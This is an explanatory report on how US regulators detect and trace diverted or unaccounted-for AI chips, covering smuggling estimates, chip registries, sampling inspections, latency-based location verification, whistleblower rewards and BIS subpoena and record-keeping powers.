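# Subpoena and investigative powers for tracing missing AI chips

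## AI chips, export controls and what "missing" means

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, powerful enough to fall under export controls on advanced computing. Developers connect thousands of these chips to train large AI models, and use many more to run the models for customers. Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking or restricting the chips and the data centres they run in. It appeals mostly because chips are easier to control than trained models, which are files that can be sent across a border in minutes. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and comes from a supply chain with only a few firms at the top.

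American firms design most of the best chips, and the United States has used that position mainly against China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of advanced AI that worry officials. Chinese developers badly want the chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025, only two of them trained on Chinese hardware. This dependence on foreign chips is why the controls can constrain Chinese developers, but it also makes smuggling profitable.

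The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the export controls on AI chips. It takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which it writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an exporter needs a licence under the EAR depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS brings civil and administrative cases against violators, while the Justice Department prosecutes knowing or wilful violations. The two kinds of case often run in parallel, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies in the trade.

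BIS is small for the work it has to do. Its budget was $191 million in mid-2025, and Congress has since approved a 23 percent increase. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They also estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the agency's annual spending on export enforcement.

### From foundry to data centre

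An H100 starts at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that etches Nvidia's design onto silicon wafers. TSMC's records of lot numbers, wafer counts and yields together show the maximum number of chips that can exist. After packaging and testing, the chip has a serial number, which Nvidia's sales records link to a buyer.

The buyer is usually a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell. It mounts eight H100s in a server, gives the server its own serial number, and keeps a build record linking the server to its chips. It sells the server either directly to a data-centre operator or through a distributor. That sale produces a purchase order, an invoice and, if the seller is careful, a file on who the customer is and what the customer says the servers are for. A distributor that resells the server creates a second set of these documents, which the server maker may never see.

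A freight forwarder, the firm that arranges transport, adds an air waybill and the customs declarations at each end. If the server leaves from the United States, someone also files an electronic export declaration naming the exporter, the final recipient, the value and the item's control classification. A server assembled in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia has no such US filing. The EAR still cover it because they apply to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, but BIS has to learn of the shipment some other way.

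At the data centre, the operator logs the delivery, enters the server in an asset inventory and starts paying for its electricity. The seller sometimes learns where the server is from later warranty claims and support requests.

There are plenty of records, but they are held by half a dozen companies in several countries, and much of their content only repeats what the previous party chose to write down. Such records can be unreliable, as prosecutors' allegations in the ALX Solutions case, which the Justice Department announced in August 2025, illustrate. Two Chinese nationals allegedly set up the California company 20 days after the licence requirement for the chips in question began. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the complaint, the company classified controlled chips as low-technology consumer goods and named freight forwarders in the "final recipient" box. The payments allegedly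 came from firms in China and Hong Kong that did not appear on the shipping papers. A chip registry, a single record of each chip's identity, holder and location, would join these scattered files together.

### Four situations that get called "missing"

A diverted chip is one sent to a place, user or use that its licence or the law forbids. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Justice Department case from December 2025, prosecutors say a network diverted chips by buying them through straw purchasers, moving them to American warehouses, covering the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand and declaring the goods as "adapters". One defendant, the owner of the Texas company Hao Global, has pleaded guilty. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, attributes 1,776 H100s to the company based on the plea deal.

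An unaccounted-for chip is one whose location or holder cannot be confirmed from records, whether or not anyone broke the law. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there.

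A chip can also seem to be missing when it is somewhere it may lawfully be but its record is wrong. Such mistakes rarely reach a courtroom or a newspaper, so the example here is hypothetical. A technician replaces a failed board with a spare, but the operator's inventory keeps the old serial number. The next auditor finds an unlisted chip and can't find the listed one. If Nvidia's later count at Megaspeed is right, a good part of the 50,000 may turn out to be misreported in a similar way.

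With remote rental, by contrast, the chip stays in a country such as Malaysia, and a customer who could not lawfully take delivery of it uses it over the internet. Megaspeed also rented servers in Southeast Asia this way to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal for a long time. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed that position sharply in November 2026.

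Diverted, unaccounted-for and misreported chips are all missing hardware, and investigators have to find out where they are. With remote rental, investigators instead have to find out who is using the chips. An inspector could visit the Malaysian data centre and match every serial number to the list without learning anything about the users. The evidence for that is in customer contracts, access logs and bank transfers.

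At the start of an investigation, diverted, unaccounted-for and misreported chips look the same, because in each case there is a serial number on a list and an empty slot in a rack. Only a diverted chip is by definition evidence that someone broke the rules, and investigators usually need records from several companies to show that a chip was diverted.

### What the rules require now

The United States has controlled AI chips as a class since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. An exporter needs a licence to send them to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It also needs one to send them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Frankfurt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing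 Items* (2026). Until this year, BIS presumed that it would refuse such licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau.

The cut-off is a "total processing performance" below 21,000, plus a limit on memory bandwidth. The performance score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's newer B200 scores roughly 36,000 and stays under the presumption of denial. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that it will ship no more than half as much to China and Macau as to US users. An independent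 American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places.

Few chips seem to have moved this way so far. House committee records show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By November, Grunewald put the number of H200s that had entered mainland China at about 40,000.

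The newest export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as diversion risks, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one and the exporter files reports. The rule also covers remote rental. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s' worth. A data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's statements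 about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may well dispute past deals too.

### How many chips

Nobody has counted the chips that smugglers have taken into China. What exists is a handful of models built on court papers and journalism.

Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers active on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each seemed to sell in a year. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call that data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work through 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that counts a more powerful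 chip as several H100s.

The most thorough estimate is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch worked from both ends of the trade:

- On the export side it built a database of alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It marked them down for allegations that may be false or chips that may never have arrived, then scaled up on the assumption that roughly a quarter of diversion comes to light. Median: 530,000.
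- On the Chinese side it repeated the sellers-times-volume method, with somewhere between 20 and 200 sellers in 2025, and added a margin for buyers who skip the brokers. Median: 700,000.

Epoch then blended the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side. The blended median is closer to the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails.

The overlap between the two methods is only somewhat reassuring, because both rely on some of the same news stories. The detection rate matters most, and it is close to a guess. Epoch based it on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed anything from 10 percent upwards. Two entries also supply nearly nine-tenths of the case database. One is the Supermicro prosecution, where the indictment alleges diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion but explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The other is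 Megaspeed, whose 50,000 chips were unaccounted for when the press reported on them and may not be missing at all. Epoch allowed for this by letting the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero in its simulations. Even so, people quote the total as "smuggled chips" when it is based partly on chips that an auditor simply could not find.

Most newer figures are higher. In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, because importing countries tend to record where goods were made, while exporting countries tend to record where the shipper says they are going. Also in September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates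 illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

The highest estimate comes from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on 4 December that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At around 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million H100s, which is above Epoch's median but within its range. The figure may also include most of another year of smuggling. Epoch's total still looks like the one to use because it has a published method and an error range.

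None of these estimates would help an investigator find a particular chip. Grunewald and Fist point out that this requires the exporter's name, the identities of the people in the deal and the devices' serial numbers. An investigator may first request this information, but the holder is free to refuse. The next step is to compel its disclosure, usually by subpoena. Authorities can then use their powers to inspect the place where the chips should be, seize hardware or stop it in transit, and finally charge whoever moved it.

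## How a regulator learns that chips are missing

An investigation has to start from a fact about a particular company, shipment or serial number. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a report on chip tracking for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that BIS draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations, and end-use checks. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that controlled goods are where they should be. These sources have led to prosecutions, but Epoch AI assumes in its model that about three-quarters of diversion goes undetected.

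Researchers have proposed routine checks that would find more missing chips, including a registry, random counts and signals from the chips themselves. All of these checks would also raise false alarms, and BIS has few people to investigate them.

### Records that do not match

The easiest way for a regulator to find missing chips is to check the records that companies and customs offices already keep. If a server maker invoices 400 servers and the buyer's warehouse logs 350, then 50 are unaccounted for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor would look for such gaps in a random sample of exports. The auditor first checks whether the licence, the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of what the chips are for agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares those documents with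 the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. BIS already has the authority to make these checks, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and would use it mainly to check that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers. Smugglers forge documents, and American auditors often can't get resellers' papers. Still, a mismatch in one shipment's papers is a decent lead because it comes with names and dates. The mismatch may also come from a split delivery, a return for repair or a typing error, which an honest company can usually show quickly.

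National customs statistics support a much weaker suspicion. The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian figures is a reason to look harder at that route, but it doesn't identify any exporter. Records of individual shipments are more useful. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, so the average shipment was worth roughly as much as one eight-chip server. C4ADS could count only chips that were named in the shipping papers, so its method misses shippers who used a vague description such as "computer parts". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, rates trade-data analysis as ready to use now.

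US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker that turns up in Shenzhen is far stronger evidence than a discrepancy in paperwork. But officers can only use one on a shipment they already suspect, and it shows where a crate went but not who arranged the diversion.

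### A chip registry

A chip registry would make such comparisons much easier. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), credits the idea to two 2023 papers by Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe it more fully in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to halt the training of dangerous AI systems, which requires knowing where the chips are.

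Under one proposed registry, the manufacturer registers each chip at the factory under a cryptographic identifier, either embedded in the hardware or linked to its firmware. The registry also records every later transfer, including the new owner, location and declared use. Auditors compare the entries with the factory's output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large computing companies. Software checks for oddities, such as a chip registered to one laboratory that starts reporting from another region. An international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would keep the registry, and national customs agencies would seize undeclared chips.

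These records should account for every registered chip. Suppose a factory registers 10,000 chips, and a year later the entries list 7,000 in data centres, 1,500 in warehouses and 300 as scrapped. The other 1,200 are unaccounted for, and the last entry for each one names the company that had it. Investigators would then have the missing chips' serial numbers and know which companies to ask about them. That is enough to justify demanding an explanation, but not nearly enough to accuse anyone.

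Grunewald and Fist propose a smaller measure that BIS could set up with its existing powers and budget. Anyone who initiated a deal that changed the ownership or location of more than 100 controlled items, and that involved a foreign party or place, would have to report it to BIS within a month. The export category they chose includes complete servers, so if BIS counted each server as one item, a sale of 100 servers containing 800 chips would not have to be reported. A reseller could also fly servers from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong well before the report was due. The proposal's advantage is that a reseller who skipped the report or lied in it would break a US rule, and BIS may find that easier to prove than where the chips went.

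A registry is only as accurate as the reports it receives. A smuggler can go on reporting that chips are in a Malaysian warehouse long after they have left, and the registry's totals will still balance. Honest companies will forget to report repairs, mergers and moves between their own buildings. No government has run a chip registry, so nobody knows how many discrepancies would be clerical errors. The millions of chips already sold would also have to be added from whatever records their owners still have.

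Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and points out that fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips this advanced in 2023, so there are few places to register them. Mobile phones already have a similar system, in which each phone has a unique number and a network can refuse one that its owner has reported stolen. But a phone is of little use until it joins a network. An AI chip can work for years without contacting any outside authority, so a regulator would need a separate way to check that registered chips are where their owners say.

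### Counting chips

The most direct way is to inspect the data centre. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and logs of what arrived. The inspectors then choose serial numbers at random and check that those chips are there. They shouldn't rely on the operator's list alone, but BIS has no good list of its own. Its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, which may be very different from what is in the building today. US record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs, but data centres with a special pre-approved status must keep them and report twice a year.

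Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Let N be the number that should be there, d the number missing, and β the chance the inspectors will accept of finding nothing wrong when d chips really are gone. The number of serial numbers to check is then about

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

The formula comes from considering the missing chips one at a time. A random sample of n chips skips the first missing one with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, it skips the second with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all d of them. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the sample skips every missing chip. The denominators run from N down to N − d + 1, so replacing each with their average, N − (d − 1)/2, turns the product into a simple power. Setting that power equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

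For a stock of 10,000 chips and 95 percent confidence (β = 0.05), the results are:

| Chips missing | Share of stock | Serial numbers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | about 59 |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 580 |
| 5 | 0.05% | about 4,500 |

Inspectors can find a large gap by checking only a few chips. A gap like the one Nvidia first reported at Megaspeed, 50,000 chips out of 136,000, would show up in a random sample of seven. The sample needed grows quickly as the loss gets smaller. To be confident of noticing five missing chips, less than one server's worth, inspectors would have to check almost half the stock.

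The formula gives only the chance that a sample includes at least one missing chip. If inspectors find one missing chip in a sample of 59, the total number missing could be anywhere from a handful to about 900, so they have to keep counting.

Inspectors also have to recognise fakes. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. If inspectors detect only half the fakes they examine, they need a sample roughly twice as large. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works. They also recommend using the serial number as a first screen, then verifying the identity of a powered-on chip cryptographically.

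Repairs that staff don't record in the inventory can make chips seem to be missing when they aren't. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If its staff never updated the inventory, a sample of 580 chips after three years would include about eight with the wrong serial numbers, even without any theft. Repair records will often explain these mismatches.

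BIS doesn't have the staff for visits, so Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having owners send in chips for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips were secretly in China would struggle to meet the deadline. They rate this as highly effective, but Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that mail-in and video inspections both fall short on security. Feldgoise's view seems safer for now, because embassy staff would have to recognise a good fake. A missed deadline would still be a useful lead, once BIS had ruled out a public holiday or a slow courier.

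### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is without anyone visiting or shipping it. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the time limits how far it can be from the landmark.

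Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or further north in China.

A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route. If the same chip takes 25 milliseconds to reply, it could be 2,500 kilometres away, far enough to be in Hainan, but it could equally be just across the strait in Malaysia on a congested line. IAPS gives the example of data from Moscow that travelled 11,050 kilometres to reach New York, about 7,500 kilometres away. Timing alone can therefore rule out China as a chip's location but can't confirm it.

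A stricter test fails more chips that are where their owners say they are. Some signals, such as radio, travel faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious regulator could base the test on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no smuggler can beat. This limit allows about 150 kilometres of distance per millisecond of round trip, so the same reply time means the chip could be anywhere in a much larger area. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS guessed that nearby equipment would fail to prove its location under this limit perhaps more than half the time.

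Owners can also tamper with the measurement. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Requiring a fast reply removes most of the benefit of adding delay, though a private high-speed line can still make a chip seem somewhat closer than it is. Theft of the key is a bigger worry, because another machine could then reply in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. The method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

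#### When a chip doesn't reply

A chip that doesn't reply may be switched off, broken, behind a firewall that blocks the landmark, or in China. Chips can't reply until somebody installs them and connects them to a network, so the method gives no information while they are in transit or storage, where smugglers have many chances to divert them.

Suppose, for illustration, that exporters have sold 100,000 chips, smugglers have taken 1,000 of them to China, and all 1,000 are silent. If 2 percent of the other 99,000 are silent in any given week for ordinary reasons, that adds 1,980 silent chips, so only about a third of the alarms would involve smuggling. With 100 smuggled chips, the share would fall to about 5 percent.

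A regulator can do better by looking at patterns. If 400 chips from one buyer stop responding in the same week, that warrants a phone call that day, whereas 400 scattered over 50 data centres probably don't. IAPS also suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, which may mean that someone has moved the chip or that the data centre has changed its internet connection.

#### Tests and deployments

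Published tests of the technique on AI chips are still small. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combined timing with a hardware fingerprint and used 167 landmarks to place an older Nvidia chip, a V100, within 270 kilometres of its declared site. The test placed a newer B200 within 44 kilometres and rejected all 11 decoys. Eleven decoys are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that failed one time in five would still reject all 11 about 9% of the time. An error of 270 kilometres is small enough to rule out China for a chip in Singapore, but not for one in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

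Commercial use has moved faster. *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* (The Decoder) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software as a way for data-centre operators to monitor their own equipment, starting with Blackwell chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to verify the location and identity of their products with its free Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers itself.

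That is a serious deployment, but Nvidia announced it for neoclouds, and much of the known smuggling went through resellers and shell companies that never ran a data centre. Nvidia has published no error rate for the tool. Nvidia's requirement is a company policy, so what BIS learns from it may depend on what Nvidia chooses to pass on.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is about the price of a few dozen AI servers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Real smugglers may be better at staying offline than the simulated ones. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement,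 especially for following up an alarm.

### Sellers and insiders

Chip sellers often get the earliest warning. BIS guidance lists "red flags" that oblige an exporter to ask questions, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs or a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. Exporters are not allowed to keep themselves uninformed, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

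Grunewald and Fist argue that the law still rewards ignorance. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. BIS can fine a company that didn't know about a violation but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A seller who investigates a doubtful customer may therefore lose the sale and learn something that would make shipping a crime. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags and their products are then diverted.

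When a seller comes forward, the lead can be excellent, because the seller has the customer's name, the order and the serial numbers. The main problem is that sellers don't report everything. A company has reason to report a small reseller it can do without and to give its largest customer the benefit of the doubt. It may also not know what happened to the chips after a distributor resold them. A duty to report would help. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to tell BIS when a chip stops confirming its location, though BIS would then also receive the false alarms.

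Employees may know about smuggling that their company would rather not know about. Grunewald and Fist recount that one smuggler told reporters his strong personal relationships with sales representatives at Dell and Supermicro had helped him get thousands of chips. Freight clerks, warehouse staff and accountants also see parts of these deals. But people can lose their jobs for reporting an employer, and BIS's existing rewards cover only some reports of sanctions violations.

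The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025, would pay informants out of violators' penalties. It is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. Grunewald and Fist credit the programme with helping to bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. They also estimate that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. At the SEC's rates, an informant in such a case would receive at least $20 million.

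The bill's new fund would also pay for reviewing tips and protecting informants from retaliation. Grunewald and Fist want informants who have a lawyer to be able to stay anonymous, and they stress quick review because long delays have weakened other programmes. They would go further and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty. A similar provision in the law on fraud against the government produced about 70 percent of the cases under that law in 2022 and about 90 percent of the money recovered.

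Rewards could be less effective in export cases than in securities cases. A share of a penalty is worth nothing if the violator is a Hong Kong shell company with no money. Many of the people who see chips change hands work in Malaysia or Singapore, where a ban on retaliation by US employers would do little to protect them. Large rewards will also attract speculative tips and malicious ones from competitors and former employees, and BIS would need staff to sort through them.

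Even so, a good tip can be more useful than any of the technical methods. It may contain everything an enforcement case needs. More often, an informant knows roughly what happened and who has the invoices, and investigators then have to get the invoices from an unwilling company.

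## Compelling records and testimony

BIS's powers to compel records and testimony are in ECRA's enforcement section, section 4820 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under paragraph (a)(2), BIS may "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the export-control statute. Under paragraph (a)(3), it may "by subpoena require any person to appear and testify", with or without documents. BIS can issue this administrative subpoena without asking a judge, but needs a judge to enforce it if the recipient refuses.

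The subpoena power also seems to cover more people. It applies to "any person", so BIS could apparently subpoena a warehouse landlord or an accountant who had no part in an export.

### From a phone call to contempt

Most contact between BIS and a company starts informally. Carlson and Huneke, in *Avoid Kicking the Hornet's Nest*, a two-part guide for company lawyers, report that BIS agents made more than 1,700 outreach visits in the 2023 fiscal year. Officially these visits are educational, but if a case follows, agents can use whatever they heard. BIS also sends "red flag" letters, which warn a seller that a customer may have illegally passed on the same kind of product before. BIS then treats the seller as knowing that another violation is highly probable. If the seller ships anyway, BIS will want to see how the seller concluded that the customer was safe.

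The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually asks for particular records before it demands them. Under its *Recordkeeping* rules, part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations, even an informal request bars a company from destroying the requested records without written permission, including records it has already kept longer than the rules require. An agent can therefore prevent a distributor from destroying its files on one customer's orders by phoning to ask for them. The duty covers only the records that BIS asks for, so a vague request may protect very little.

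The next step is a formal demand for records. Under section 758.7 of the EAR, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require exporters, carriers, intermediate recipients and end users to produce invoices, orders, letters of credit, packing lists and correspondence. They can also question anyone. A company that refuses to produce a record it is legally required to produce violates the EAR, and BIS can fine it for that alone. Lying to the agents can bring much harsher penalties. In 2023, Scott Communications, a small Montana company, its owner and a related firm accepted a 20-year export ban after BIS accused them of trying to send two Motorola radios to Iran through Jordan and of making false statements in interviews.

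If the company still doesn't cooperate, BIS can issue an investigative subpoena, the kind that matters for tracing chips, without having charged anyone. Once BIS has formally charged someone, either side can instead ask an administrative law judge, who hears the agency's cases, to issue a subpoena. BIS's *Subpoenas* rule requires that side to show substantial reason to believe it couldn't get the evidence otherwise.

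If the recipient of an investigative subpoena refuses to comply, BIS has to petition a federal district court, which notifies the recipient, holds a hearing and decides whether to order compliance. A person who disobeys the order is in contempt, and the judge can fine or jail them until they comply.

A determined recipient can delay enforcement for months. In the Ninth Circuit's *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026), the Justice Department had served an administrative subpoena on an online clinic in June 2025, under a health-care statute. A district judge threw it out that October. The appeals court reversed that decision in August 2026, but sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the demand was too broad. Fourteen months after the subpoena, no court had ordered the clinic to produce anything. A similar delay in a chip investigation would give a smuggler ample time to move a server,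 which can be done in an afternoon.

Most companies in the chip trade have good reasons not to fight a BIS subpoena. They need export licences from the agency, which can also reduce a penalty for exceptional cooperation. Carlson and Huneke expect BIS subpoenas to be broad and advise companies to start negotiating over priorities as soon as they receive one. By the time a subpoena arrives, a company has lost the chance to earn credit for voluntarily disclosing a violation, so it has an incentive to come forward earlier.

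BIS seems to be issuing more subpoenas. In April 2025, Ashley Craig, counsel to the American freight forwarders' association, reported "increased activity by way of administrative subpoenas" in Export Compliance Daily's *Gov't May Be Issuing More Export Control-Related Subpoenas, Industry Lawyer Says*. This is one lawyer's impression, and BIS publishes no regular count. Nvidia has received both records requests and subpoenas over Megaspeed.

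### What companies have to keep

Part 762 covers contracts, correspondence, notes, books of account and financial records about exports and about later transfers the company knows of. It applies to everyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in the deal, including freight forwarders. The Census Bureau's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* rule separately requires exporters, their agents and carriers to keep shipping documents for five years.

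The period under part 762 is also five years, but it runs from the latest of the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a seller exports a server in March 2023 and the buyer diverts it in January 2025, the seller has to keep the file until January 2030 if it learns of the diversion, but only until March 2028 if it never does.

The controls on AI chips date from October 2022, so companies can start discarding the earliest records five years later, in October 2027. For certain transactions under Treasury sanctions, the record-keeping period rose from five years to ten in March 2025, according to *BIS, OFAC Issue New Rules on Voluntary Self-Disclosures, Penalty Determinations, Recordkeeping*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. Ten years would suit AI chips better, because they can change hands several times before anyone notices they are missing.

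A bigger problem is that part 762 requires companies to keep the records they make or receive, not to create new ones. It mentions serial numbers only for firearms. A distributor that scans every server's serial number onto a packing list has to keep the list, but one that writes just "40 servers" on the invoice complies by keeping the invoice. Warranty certificates and sales summaries, which might show where a product ended up, are exempt.

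Even companies that keep serial numbers may not be able to search their records by them. If a company stores digital images in place of its original papers, its system must be able to find a transaction by party, country or document number. BIS may therefore have to know who sold a chip before it can get the company to find the chip's file.

### Tying a serial number to a place

To trace a missing chip, investigators have to match one company's records to the next company's using a number or name that appears in both.

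| Holder | Records to ask for | What they connect |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Build record | Chip serial number to server serial number |
| Distributor | Invoice, packing list | Server serial number to a buyer, an address and a shipment |
| Freight forwarder | Booking, air waybill, proof of delivery | Shipment to the address where someone signed for it |
| Bank | Wire transfers, letter of credit | Invoice to the company that paid |
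| Data centre | Receiving log, rack inventory, customer contract | Server serial number to a rack and a customer |

The forwarder's records are often the weak point, because they typically identify crates and not the machines inside. Suppose a distributor sends 40 servers to a warehouse in Malaysia, and two weeks later another forwarder collects 38 crates for Hong Kong. The waybills show that 38 servers probably left, but not which two stayed, unless someone wrote down the serial numbers when the crates went out.

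A shipment's weight can help when its description is vague or false. Forty servers at about 130 kilograms each weigh 5.2 tonnes before packaging. If the forwarder's air waybill for the whole order lists 2 tonnes, at most 15 servers were on that flight, and the investigator should ask about the rest.

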